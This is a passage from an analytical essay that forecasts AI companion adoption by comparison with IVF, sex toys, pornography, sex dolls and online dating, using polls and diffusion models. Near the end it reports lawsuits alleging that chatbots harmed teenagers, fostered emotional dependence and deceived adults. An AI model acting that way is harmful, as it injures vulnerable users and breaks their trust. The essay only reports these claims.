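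The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group wary of human genetic engineering, objects to this use of IVF's history. It argues that the public greeted IVF with fascination and approval, so there was no great change in opinion to cite. If that is right, IVF fails the second condition. The 1969 poll counts against the objection, though it measured feelings about something nobody had yet done, and its question was different. The fairest reading is that the stigma was real but most people had dropped it within nine years of that poll, only days after the first IVF birth.

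Change after that was slow. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, a study of Australian polls, found that support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, or less than half a point a year. In the United States, Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* found in 2024 that 82% considered IVF morally acceptable. Compared with the 60% of 1978, that is also a rise of about half a point a year, although the two questions differ. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports a Pew survey from spring 2025 in which 9% called IVF morally wrong.

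Use of IVF grew much faster than approval of it. *Beliefs, attitudes and funding of assisted reproductive technology* reports that 11,323 babies were born through IVF and related methods in 1989 and 404,364 in 2010, counting only countries that reported figures. Kiefer (2003), in *Gallup Brain*, called IVF "relatively common" among couples who had difficulty conceiving. That counts as spreading under the definition above. However, most adults never need IVF, so the share who have ever used it is almost certainly below 10%. By the standard proposed for AI companions, IVF would still be a niche technology, even though it is one of the best accepted in the group.

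### Vibrators

Electric vibrators have been on sale for more than a century, but there is little record of what people first thought of them, and no early poll seems to exist. The better evidence of disapproval is recent. Texas banned the sale of sex toys until a federal court struck the law down in 2008. In 2012 AARP, the American organisation for older people, was still rebutting the beliefs that a woman who needs a vibrator has something wrong with her and that no real man would use one with a partner. Vibrators therefore meet the second condition only loosely.

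Figures on use are better, though not ideal. Live Science's *Half of Americans Use Vibrators, Study Claims* describes two 2009 surveys, which the industry helped fund, of more than 2,000 women and 1,000 men aged 18 to 60. Over half of the women and 45% of the men had used a vibrator. *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, a 2020 review, similarly reports lifetime use of about 50% among heterosexual men and women in the United States and Germany.

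Sex and Psychology's *How Sex Toys Are Revolutionizing Our Sex Lives* reports lower figures from a later American survey. In 2024 the Kinsey Institute, working with a sex toy brand, found that 44% of women and 27% of men had used toys during masturbation. The two American surveys nominally satisfy the third condition, but because the later question left out use with a partner and the sample included people up to the age of 88, they don't show whether use rose, fell or stayed level after 2009.

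According to *Bringing sex toys out of the dark*, sex toy purchases in March 2020 were 94% higher than a year earlier in France, 124% higher in Italy and 300% higher in Spain. This temporary rise is weak evidence of any decline in shame, because it came in the first weeks of the Covid lockdowns, when people were stuck at home and shops were shut. People can also order a vibrator online, in plain packaging, while still feeling embarrassed about it.

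The evidence that stigma around sex toys fell comes mainly from how companies now sell them. *How Customers Evaluate Genitalia versus Torso Sex Toys on Amazon.com* describes decades of increasingly abstract designs, such as plain silver cylinders, which sellers present as wellness products. Retailers would be unlikely to display them so openly if customers were likely to be disgusted. This evidence is sensible but indirect, and it applies only to some countries. Ghana has criminalized sex toys, and *Social Media Reactions to Sex Toy Criminalization in Ghana* found strong resistance to them on religious and sexual grounds.

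### Internet pornography

Pornography is much older than the internet, but the web made it cheap, private and available at any hour. The US Congress reacted quickly with the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which made it a crime to show indecent material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck down the core of the law a year later.

Gallup's yearly question covers pornography of every kind, and it provides the best attitude series for any of these technologies. Gallup (2018) reported that acceptance rose six points between 2011 and 2017 and another seven by 2018. The Catholic magazine America (2018) gives the 2018 level as 43%, which implies 36% in 2017 and 30% in 2011. Baptist Standard's *Gallup poll reveals Americans’ views on moral issues* gives the 2025 figure, and The Washington Times (2026) reports a nine-point fall between 2022 and 2026.

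| Year | Americans who find pornography morally acceptable |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 30% |
| 2017 | 36% |
| 2018 | 43% |
| 2022 | 40% |
| 2025 | 35% |
| 2026 | 31% |

Acceptance in this series ended almost where it had started fifteen years earlier, even though it rose 13 points in the seven years to 2018. Extending that rise in a straight line to 2026 gives an acceptance rate of about 58%, nearly double what Gallup found. Any forecast that extends a decade of online dating data in a straight line could be wrong in the same way.

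The peak in acceptance of pornography came partly from a jump in a single year. Among people aged 18 to 34, acceptance rose from 48% to 59% between 2017 and 2018. A Gallup analyst suggested that Stormy Daniels, an adult film actress then in the news as a critic of President Trump, had given pornography some moral credibility. If so, the gain was likely to fade as the news story did.

Measured disapproval also depends on how the question is asked. Gallup asks whether pornography is acceptable or wrong, and 64% called it wrong in 2026, according to Zeale (2026). Pew offered a third answer, "not a moral issue", which 32% chose, while 52% called viewing pornography wrong. By either measure, pornography draws far more disapproval than IVF. Younger adults are more tolerant than older ones, but Evans and Corichi show that the share calling it wrong is 45% both among people aged 18 to 29 and among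 those aged 30 to 49.

Measures of use are less reliable than measures of attitude, because people have reason to hide their use. *Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women*, a 2026 study of people attracted to women, found that 98% of its 649 participants had watched pornography. People who volunteer to look at nude pictures for a study are not typical of all adults, but even if the share among all adults were half as high, it would be well above 30%.

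Internet pornography is the clearest example of a technology that spread while remaining stigmatized. If 60% of adults have watched pornography and 52% think watching it is wrong, then at least 12% have watched it and think it is wrong (60 + 52 − 100). The real overlap is probably larger. However, Pew and Gallup asked about the act, and people may judge the act more harshly than they judge a friend who does it, so the polls may overstate the stigma.

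### Sex dolls and robots

The boldest predictions concern life-size sex dolls and the robots that manufacturers are developing from them. *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots* opens with two predictions for 2050. David Levy, an early advocate of marriage between people and robots, expected love and sex with robots to be perfectly normal by then. The futurologist Ian Pearson expected people to be having more sex with robots than with each other. That year is still nearly a quarter of a century away, so neither prediction has failed yet.

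Disapproval is easy to document. *How Customers Evaluate Genitalia versus Torso Sex Toys on Amazon.com* says that users of full-body dolls and of torso toys, which reproduce part of a body, face stigma and criticism from some feminists. It also reports signs that this might be easing for torso toys. Buyers were willing to describe their experiences in public reviews, and 9% of the reviews mentioned using the toy with a partner.

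Reliable counts of doll owners are much harder to find, and the closest thing in recent research is a measure of curiosity. In *Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women*, 66% of participants who had watched pornography had never seen any that featured dolls, while 60% had never seen any made by AI, so the far newer product had reached slightly more of them. Watching a video of a doll is very different from buying one, though. Low use is a reasonable guess because dolls are expensive, a life-size figure is difficult to hide, and there is no sign that ownership is common.

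Dolls and robots fail the third condition on a strict reading, but they are worth keeping as a provisional case so that the group includes at least one technology that did not succeed. Leaving them out would reintroduce survivorship bias. Pollsters ask about things that many people do or that politicians are fighting over, so a product that sells to a few people and then stagnates attracts no regular surveys. A rule that demands survey data therefore tends to exclude failures. It excludes Second Life, a virtual world launched in 2003 where some users dated and married through their avatars. Second Life would have been a useful comparison, but there are no good figures with dates on how the public viewed those relationships.

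### Sorting the cases

| Technology | Early disapproval | Change over time | Position now | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF | Majority thought it against God's will, 1969 | 60% in favour by 1978, 82% found it acceptable by 2024 | 9–10% call it wrong; usual among couples who need it | Stigma fell and use spread |
| Vibrators | Sales bans and shaming beliefs, mostly recorded late | About half of adults had used one by 2009, after a century on sale | Sold as wellness products; no attitude series | Stigma fell and use spread (provisional) |
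| Internet pornography | Federal law of 1996 | Acceptance 30% in 2011, 43% in 2018, 31% in 2026 | 52–64% call it wrong; use very common | Use spread while stigma stayed |
| Sex dolls and robots | Users face stigma and criticism | No reliable series | Use probably low | Both stayed low (provisional) |

Of the four cases, two (50%) ended with less stigma and wider use, one (25%) with wide use and lasting stigma, and one (25%) with little of either. These shares are base rates, meaning how often each outcome occurred in the reference class.

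Three of the technologies came into wide use, while two became accepted. If wide use means at least 30% of adults, vibrators and pornography qualify, but IVF and dolls do not. Only vibrators combine reduced stigma with mass adoption, the outcome that advocates of AI companions expect. However, the evidence for a strong early stigma is weaker for vibrators than for any of the other technologies.

The base rates also depend heavily on which technologies are included. At least two others could be added. Birth control easily meets all three conditions. Americans once went to prison for distributing it, and 83% found it morally acceptable in 2026. That was a record low after a seven-point fall in one year, so even widespread acceptance can decline. Human cloning also meets the conditions, since it would serve reproduction and Gallup has measured disapproval of it for 25 years. The case against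 including it is that nobody can buy it, so its lack of users has little to do with shame. Online dating could be added too, but advocates picked it because it had succeeded.

| Cases in the group | Stigma fell and use spread | Use spread while stigma stayed | Both stayed low |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Without vibrators, or without IVF | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Without internet pornography | 67% | 0% | 33% |
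| Without dolls and robots | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| With birth control | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| With online dating | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| With human cloning | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Only IVF and internet pornography | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Adding or dropping one technology can shift the share with a favourable outcome between a third and two thirds. An advocate could leave out pornography because it is not a relationship, and a sceptic could leave out IVF because it is a medical treatment. Both exclusions sound reasonable, but choosing one over the other doubles or halves the estimate. The last row keeps only the two cases that meet all three conditions without special pleading, which are too few for the percentages to mean much.

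### How much four cases can support

The 50% figure is very uncertain, since two successes in four independent trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 93%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the formula assumes randomly drawn cases, and these are the ones that came to mind and had some data. The cases also aren't independent, because attitudes to sex loosened across American society in the late twentieth century, which would have helped several of these technologies at once. Gallup now finds that the shift towards permissive views has largely stopped or reversed, so a technology that arrives in the 2020s may not get the same help.

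A forecaster can cautiously turn such a small group into a starting estimate by adding one imaginary case to each outcome before calculating the shares. This avoids giving an outcome a probability of zero just because nobody listed an example. The original four cases then give 3 in 7, or 43%, for less stigma with wider use, and 2 in 7, or 29%, for each of the other two outcomes. The forecaster should be ready to revise these numbers substantially in response to any good evidence about AI companions themselves.

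The cases are more useful for ruling out claims that something always or never happens, since one counterexample is enough. IVF shows that a majority can come to approve of an intimate technology within a decade of condemning it. Pornography shows that a technology can reach a very large share of adults while most people still call it wrong. It also shows that acceptance can rise for years and then fall back to where it began.

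## Working out whether falling stigma causes adoption

Since a technology can spread widely while most people still disapprove of it, as pornography did, the argument from online dating needs a causal link between fading stigma and growing use. There are at least four candidates:

- Stigma lowers the ceiling. Some people who would otherwise use the product never will, so it ends up with fewer users.
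- Stigma slows the spread. The same people take up the product in the end, but they wait longer.
- Stigma hides use. People use the product just as much and keep quiet about it.
- Stigma fades because use has spread. Something else brings the users in, and familiarity then wears down the disapproval.

Suppose disapproval of AI companions halves by 2035. If stigma had been limiting how many people would ever use them, more people will eventually do so. If it had only been delaying adoption, about the same number will use them, but sooner. If it had been leading people to conceal their use, polls will show a rise that never took place. And if stigma fades only because use has spread, its decline reflects growth that has already happened, so predicting the decline doesn't help predict use. More than one of these can be true at once.

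### Waiting for other people to go first

Doing something embarrassing usually gets easier as more people do it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) analysed such choices by giving each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. His main example is a riot, but he meant the model to cover the spread of innovations too, such as birth control among village women who wait until enough neighbours have adopted it.

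In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. With two people rioting, the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

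If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window. But everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one person. The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51, a change too small for any survey to detect.

Secrecy can stop the spread in the same way. Suppose the original 100 people are deciding whether to try a dating site. If the person with threshold 1 joins but tells nobody, the person with threshold 2 sees only one user and keeps waiting, so the total stays at two. Stigma that at first only hides use can therefore end up limiting it, as long as people are waiting for others to join.

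Granovetter found similar jumps when thresholds followed a bell curve around an average of 25. As the spread of thresholds widened, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. A forecaster who knows only the average strength of the stigma can't tell which side of such a jump a society is on. Low use also doesn't prove that most people reject a product, since many may be waiting for a few others to start.

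Real crowds are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to such changes. If just one person with a threshold of 2 in the stalled crowd acted early on a whim, the riot would start again.

A better-known number comes from Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. Their model predicts that a committed minority can overturn a convention once it makes up about 25% of a group. They tested this by planting different numbers of confederates, people working with the researchers, in groups where everyone could interact with everyone else. The figure doesn't apply to the share of people who have ever used online dating, which passed 25% at some point between 2015 and 2019. The confederates were there to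 push for the new convention, but ever-use also counts people who once had a dating profile and deleted it without telling anyone.

### Approval that people keep to themselves

Opinion can also change long before anybody notices. The French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised nearly everyone, including people who were working to bring them about. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) attributes this surprise to preference falsification, which means expressing in public a preference that differs from the one a person holds in private. Each person weighs reputation, which depends on how many others openly take the same side, against integrity, the discomfort of misrepresenting oneself. While few people speak up, reputation usually outweighs integrity and the critics keep quiet.

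In one of Kuran's numerical examples, a fifth of the population, weighted by influence, completely favours change, but nobody says so because each expects to stand alone. If people came to expect more than 15% to support the change openly, the keenest supporters would speak first. That would make it safer for the less keen to follow, until everyone publicly supported the change. Nobody's private opinion would have to shift for this to happen. In another example, the process starts only if expected support passes 50%, and it stops at 80%. In a third, no change in expectations is large enough to start it.

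In this model, a shift in private opinion can therefore create the conditions for a sudden change in what people say, but only a change in what people expect of others, or in the rewards and penalties for speaking, can trigger one. A widely reported poll might do so by showing people who privately approve how many others do too.

The model treats what people told pollsters about online dating separately from what they told their parents. An anonymous survey comes fairly close to recording private opinion, and Pew's surveys recorded a gradual change. But couples may have quite suddenly stopped inventing stories about how they met, once they realised that few people would think less of them for meeting online. No survey tracked those stories, so the evidence neither confirms nor rules out a sudden change.

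Kuran would also expect the change to look inevitable afterwards, because people who had kept quiet then reveal what they thought all along. This is a reason to distrust the feeling that online dating was bound to become respectable. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) describes computer simulations that test whether Kuran's model can explain why such sudden shifts are possible but rare.

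The model describes what people say, so it predicts more users only if we also assume that some people who privately approve of the product don't use it. If they already use it in secret and suddenly became honest about their views, poll results would shift but the number of users would barely change.

### A low ceiling and slow imitation

The Bass diffusion model produces actual numbers of users. Frank Bass published it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), tested it on sales of eleven household goods, and used it to forecast sales of colour televisions. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007), in *The Bass Model*, give a version that works one year at a time:

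n(t) = [p + (q ÷ M) × N(t − 1)] × [M − N(t − 1)]

- n(t) is the number of people who adopt the product in year t.
- N(t − 1) is the number who had adopted it by the end of the year before.
- M is the market potential, the number who will ever adopt it.
- p is the coefficient of innovation, the chance that a remaining person adopts in a given year whatever others do.
- q is the coefficient of imitation, which sets how much existing users raise that chance.

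The first bracket is the chance that someone who has not yet adopted will do so this year, and the second is the number of such people. The model includes only first purchases, so N corresponds to the number of people who have ever used the product.

Suppose M is 60% of adults, p is 0.01 and q is 0.4. The course notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* give typical averages of 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and 0.38 to 0.53 for q, so both values are within the usual range. Nobody has adopted at the start of the first year, so 0.01 × 60 = 0.6% of adults adopt that year. In the second year the chance of adopting rises to 0.01 + (0.4 ÷ 60) × 0.6 = 0.014, so another 0.014 × 59.4, or about 0.8% of adults, adopt.

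In this calculation, stigma can either halve the ceiling (M) to 30% or halve imitation (q) to 0.2.

| Years since launch | No stigma | Stigma halves the ceiling | Stigma halves imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.2% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 28.3% | 14.2% | 13.4% |
| 15 | 53.8% | 26.9% | 28.1% |
| 20 | 59.5% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
| 30 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 57.8% |

For the first fifteen years, adoption of the two stigmatised products never differs by more than two percentage points, which is within the margin of error of most surveys. After thirty years, the product with weaker imitation has almost twice as many users as the one with the lower ceiling. The difference appears earlier in yearly growth than in total adoption. With the lower ceiling, growth peaks at 3.1 points in year 11 and has halved by year 15, while with weaker imitation it is still rising in year 15.

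If stigma halved both, ever-use would be only 6.7% after ten years. That would count as niche adoption, even though ever-use would eventually reach 30%.

Lilien and colleagues warn that the model's published values of p and q have a success bias because they come from products that caught on. The basic version also holds M and q constant and assumes that users only ever encourage others to adopt. If stigma fades while a product is spreading, M and q both change, and a curve fitted to the early years will be wrong.

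Something similar happened with online dating. *Disintermediating your friends* reports that, in data from 2009, the share of new heterosexual couples who met online seemed to have levelled off at around 22%. A forecast that took 22% as the ceiling would have been far too low, because the share reached 39% by 2017. It is unclear whether fading stigma or something else raised the ceiling.

### The order of events in online dating

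If falling stigma brought people to online dating, the stigma should have fallen first. Pew's 2013 and 2015 surveys allow a rough check because they covered both use and attitudes. The share of people aged 18 to 24 who had ever used online dating nearly tripled between the surveys, from 10% to 27%, while the share of all adults who called online daters desperate did not change.

This counts against the idea that a general fall in stigma set off the growth, but the stigma figure covers all adults, while the figure for use covers only those aged 18 to 24, who are about one in eight American adults. If the share of that group who thought online daters were desperate had fallen by 17 points, as much as their use rose, that alone would have lowered the national figure by only about two points. Smith did not break the answers down by age, so a steep fall among the young could have gone unseen.

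In the previous eight years, by contrast, disapproval fell among internet users without any clear rise in their use of dating sites.

It is plausible that the effect was delayed, and that young people would not have tried the apps in 2014 if online dating had been as embarrassing as it was in 2005. This fits Kuran's distinction between preparing a change and setting it off. But anyone who argues this also has to explain why the change came after 2013 and mainly affected people in their late teens and early twenties. Use among people aged 25 to 34 did not grow between 2013 and 2015, although they had lived through the same decline in stigma.

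### What else could have spread it

Smartphones are the obvious rival explanation. *Disintermediating your friends* traces the growth in meeting online to graphical web browsers, which arrived around 1995, and smartphones, which spread after 2007. The plateau came between the two. Phones let apps suggest people nearby and let users look for a partner anywhere. Phone apps account for at least half of the growth in couples meeting online between 2010 and 2017, and the share of online daters who had used one rose from 30% in 2013 to 54% in 2015. That leaves up to half of the growth to other causes. People aged 25 to 34 also had smartphones, so phones alone can't explain why growth was concentrated among the youngest adults.

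A new product explains the age pattern better. Tinder launched at full scale in the summer of 2013, just after Pew's survey that spring, and the online appendix to *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults*, by Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong, links the jump among young adults to the launch. The three economists describe how the company mainly targeted college students, finding socially influential ones and promoting the app through fraternities and sororities, and they used this strategy to isolate the app's effects. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in a 2025 Marginal Revolution post of the same name, the launch led to a sharp and lasting increase in sexual activity but had little effect on the number of long-term relationships. *The rise of online dating and heterogamous marriages* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, also finds that launch marketing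 seems to drive swings in the popularity of dating platforms, with network effects and competition shaping what follows.

Smith credited the apps when he spoke to KCUR (2016), but his figures suggest that apps explain only part of the rise. By 2015, 22% of people aged 18 to 24 had used a dating app and 19% had used a dating website. Since 27% had used at least one, only 8% had used apps alone. Website use must also have nearly doubled, from at most 10% two years earlier. Some people may have started with an app and then tried a website, or counted the same service as both.

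Tinder's launch strategy may have worked partly by removing stigma, so its success does not rule stigma out as a cause. When the most popular people in a fraternity use an app openly, their friends have less to be embarrassed about. In Granovetter's terms, the company supplied the people with low thresholds and chose ones whose example carried extra weight. In his example, someone will join once 50% of the group has, but counts each friend as two strangers. Only 48 out of 100 people have joined, but they include 15 of this person's 20 friends, so the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. A local change like this could triple use on a campus without changing national opinion.

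Dating services also improve as they grow, because every new member is another possible partner for everyone else. So more people join even if nobody's opinion of online dating changes. In a Bass model this would show up as a high value of q, and a forecaster could easily mistake it for fading shame. Rosenfeld mentioned another possibility to Stanford News, that people increasingly trust the technology. Someone who stops worrying about fraud or murder may sign up without ever having thought online dating shameful.

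Generational replacement, in which older people die and younger ones with different habits grow up, is too slow to explain the jump in use. The group aged 18 to 24 covers seven birth years, and about two of them were replaced between the surveys. If the other five had stayed at 10%, about 70% of the 18- and 19-year-olds who joined the group would need to have tried online dating to raise the average to 27%. Most of the growth must have come from people who were already adults in 2013.

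Replacement could explain more of the slow change in attitudes. Perhaps one adult in six is replaced over ten years. If the newcomers were 30 points less likely than the people they replaced to call online daters desperate, the share who agreed would fall by five points even if nobody changed their mind. That is half the ten-point fall among internet users between 2005 and 2015. However, the 30-point gap is a guess and is probably too large.

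Of the possible explanations for the change in attitudes, more people knowing a couple who met online best fits the timing. The share of Americans who knew someone in a long-term relationship that began online rose from 15% in 2005 to 29% in 2013, and was still 29% in 2015. Disapproval fell between 2005 and 2013 and barely changed over the next two years. *Disintermediating your friends* proposes that the stigma faded as people came to know others who had found partners online. This would also explain how opinion could improve while the share of people using dating sites stayed level, because successful couples accumulate and their friends keep seeing them.

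Three surveys aren't enough to establish the direction of cause, however. As online dating becomes less embarrassing, more couples admit how they met, so more people learn that they know such a couple. The share who knew one also varied by education, from 18% of people with no more than a high school diploma to 46% of college graduates, although graduates were less than twice as likely to have dated online themselves. Graduates may know more people, or their friends may be more open about dating online.

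The evidence suggests that a new product caused the growth in online dating after 2013, and that knowing couples who had met online helped improve attitudes before then. Falling stigma may have been necessary for the growth, but there is no evidence that it was enough on its own.

### What a forecaster should see first

If stigma is limiting how many people adopt a product, growth should slow while many people still disapprove. Most people who have never tried it will say they never would, and will give embarrassment as a reason. When disapproval later falls, they should become more willing to try it before the share of people who have ever used it starts to rise again. A plateau alone doesn't show that stigma is the cause, since people also stop signing up for products that bore them.

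If stigma is only slowing the spread, the share of people who have ever tried the product should keep rising without levelling off, and more of those who haven't should say they might. Growth should start earliest in groups of friends who talk about using it. As disapproval fell, use would then grow faster from year to year.

If people are hiding their use, company records and anonymous web surveys should show more users than interviews do, even before any trend changes. As the shame faded, people would also begin to admit to use from years before. For example, a survey in 2032 might find that 25% of adults say they had tried an AI companion by 2026, when only 15% of the same age groups had said so in 2026. Online dating never had a clean test of this kind, because Pew changed its survey method just as recorded use doubled.

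If stigma fades because use has spread, use should rise first while disapproval holds steady. More people would then discover they know a user, and disapproval would fall among them first. The first step resembles what happened among young online daters between 2013 and 2015, but Pew then dropped the "desperate" question, so nobody can tell whether the later steps followed.

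## Checking whether AI companions are like online dating

Any two things are alike in some ways, so a similarity between AI companions and online dating matters to the forecast only if it affects how many American adults will ever try a companion, how soon, or how openly. Some features could increase the number of users without reducing the stigma.

### Loneliness, embarrassment and privacy

Both products serve people who have trouble finding company. For *Large Language Lovers* (2026), Lee, Bo and colleagues interviewed 13 people in close relationships with chatbots, mostly general-purpose assistants. Six said the AI met emotional needs that the people around them did not, five valued not being judged, and two said it had made them less lonely. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they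 wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people.

This similarity raises the forecast because the need already exists. The increase is small, since lonely people also turn to television, social media and pets. A sample of thirteen volunteers, recruited mainly through forums for people with AI companions, can't show how many others would choose a chatbot.

Both practices also began with a reputation for social failure. If the stereotype of AI companion users fades as the "desperate" stereotype of online daters did, by about a point a year, the forecast should rise over decades but hardly at all over five years. But the insults differ. One of Lee's interviewees said that people who post on Reddit about signs of independent behaviour in their companions get replies such as "you're mentally ill, go touch grass". Online daters could answer the charge of desperation with a happy marriage,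 but companion users can't answer a charge of delusion by pointing to a happy relationship with a chatbot, which a hostile observer may even take as proof.

People can use both online dating and AI companions in private, but companions are more private. Other members, including colleagues who live nearby, can see a dating profile, and users eventually have to meet somebody. One interviewee told relatives, including adult children, that the AI was for business. Privacy raises the forecast for use, because people who expect disapproval can avoid the disapproval by hiding their use. But it slows acceptance, because people who are waiting for others to go first don't see the hidden users.

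### When the machine is the partner

People use online dating to find a partner. Once two people have met, they no longer need the website, and their friends and parents see an ordinary couple. An AI companion is itself the partner, so the embarrassing part lasts as long as the relationship.

Early polls on IVF suggest that people accept a new technology more readily when it leads to a familiar result. Most American women accepted IVF for married couples, but few would have offered it to lesbians or gay men. A romance with a machine is also an unfamiliar result, unlike the relationships people find through online dating. This difference should make the stigma around AI companions last longer, which lowers the adoption forecast, although the evidence is only an analogy with another technology.

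Online dating also produced couples who could vouch for it, and disapproval fell as more Americans came to know such a couple. An AI companion can't join its user at dinner with friends, and a user who is happier because of one has to explain why. Lee's interviewees also became less visible as public interest in them grew, because they feared harassment and came to prefer private or invite-only forums.

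At least five of the thirteen users had human partners, and nearly all of those had told their partners about the AI. One man said his wife "likes how happy he makes me, and she doesn't mind". But a spouse's tolerance of an AI companion is less persuasive to outsiders than the wedding of a couple who met online.

However, the same difference also raises the number of people who could adopt AI companions. A dating site is only useful to people who are looking for a partner, and many older Americans had settled down before such sites existed. A married person can talk to an AI companion, even if some spouses would consider it cheating, and a single person can keep one while dating. One interviewee described the AI as filling "a different role versus a human husband or wife". The pool of possible users is therefore close to the whole adult population.

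### A product that needs no other members

A dating site needs many users to be useful, but an AI companion works as well for its first user as for its ten-millionth. AI companions can therefore spread without first building a large user base, but they don't improve just because more people join.

In the Bass model, this means a higher innovation coefficient (p) and a lower imitation coefficient (q). The earlier example used p = 0.01, q = 0.4 and a ceiling of 60% of adults. The comparison below triples p to 0.03 and halves q to 0.2.

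| Years since launch | Needs other members (p = 0.01, q = 0.4) | Needs none (p = 0.03, q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.2% | 12.1% |
| 10 | 28.3% | 30.9% |
| 15 | 53.8% | 47.6% |

The product that needs no other members has about twice as many users after five years, but the one that does need them overtakes it around the twelfth year. The values are invented, so only the pattern matters. For a forecast that ends within ten years of launch, this pattern is a modest reason to expect AI companions to have more users than online dating had at the same age.

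### Companionship that nobody went looking for

Stigma can stop someone from signing up for a dating site because signing up is a decision. Many people never decide to get an AI companion. None of Lee's 13 interviewees set out to start a romance with a chatbot. Three of the relationships grew out of practical tasks such as job applications, and four out of writing or role play.

*New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026) describes an even less deliberate case. Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in north-east China, got a smart speaker from her daughter for her birthday. She found it odd at first, but she has spoken to it every day for two years and thanks it for its answers. She asks it about the weather and what to wear, so a strict count of AI companion users might leave her out.

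General assistants raise the forecast more than any other difference between AI companions and online dating. People who already use one could turn to it for companionship without buying anything or having a companion app that a spouse might find. If 60% of American adults use a general assistant, and one in six of those users ever turned to it for company or comfort, 10% of adults would have done so and the niche prediction would fail. Mass adoption would require half of those users to do so.

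The interviews show that people take this route, but not how many. Lee's team recruited people who already had AI companions, which excluded the far larger number who asked for help with a job application and left. People who drift into companionship may also not describe it that way to a pollster, so surveys could miss some of the growth.

### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

Couples who met on a dating site can stay together if the site closes, but users may lose an AI companion when the company updates it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists vulnerability to "product sunsetting", meaning a company retiring a product, among the traits most likely to hurt users.

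On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and, with little warning, withdrew GPT-4o, which many people with AI companions preferred. Lee and colleagues analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. About a third were about model changes or ways of coping with them. The forum's tone had been slowly improving before the release, then began to worsen. In a separate survey of 43 people with AI companions, respondents ranked the AI company's influence on their relationship above that of online communities, and ranked friends and family last.

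The survey covered only people who had accepted the shame and got a companion. It left out those who were put off by ridicule, so its finding doesn't show that companies matter more than stigma.

Updates rarely ended the relationships. Users rebuilt their companions on other companies' systems, using saved instructions and chat logs. This limits the damage, but people who gave up would have been less likely to stay on the forums where the researchers recruited, so the study may have undercounted them.

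A harsher test came in China in the summer of 2026, just before new national rules took effect. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that Tencent removed the companion service from its chatbot on 30 June. ByteDance and Alibaba removed theirs from Doubao and Qwen, two of the country's most popular assistants, by 15 July. Doubao's users could move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, but Huxiu's *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, says that they could not transfer the memory of past conversations.

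*China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a woman who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her companion over two years and cried for days when she lost him. Another woman had modelled a Doubao character on her former boyfriend. According to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), she moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a copy on a third service, but neither felt the same. She said she would gladly pay to have the original back.

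A shutdown can't reduce the number of people who have ever used an AI companion, but it can discourage new users, and it leaves fewer long relationships to cite as examples. This lowers the forecast, though probably only slightly while other products remain available.

A greater danger is that general assistants may stop offering companionship. They are the products most likely to bring about mass adoption, but the companies that make them can do without companion users. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would allow mature content for users who verified their age, but it abandoned the plan in March 2026. Lee's team attributes this partly to concern about risks such as emotional over-attachment. In China too, the services that withdrew were general assistants.

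### Deaths, lawsuits and research on harm

Several families have sued Character.AI, claiming that their teenage children killed or harmed themselves after using its chatbots, as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports. NewsRadio WFLA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) mentions a mediated settlement with one family. The company's October 2026 bankruptcy filing complicates any remaining claims, because such filings normally pause lawsuits against the debtor. Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that this was a formal notice, not a lawsuit.

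Makers of general assistants face similar claims. *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) mentions suits against both OpenAI and Character.AI over emotional dependence and suicides. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

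Online dating harmed people too, including some whose dates robbed or assaulted them. New Jersey responded in 2008 by requiring dating sites to tell members whether they ran criminal background checks. But the harm usually came from another member, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 largely protects American websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's messages come from the company's own product, so the company will probably find it harder to blame someone else.

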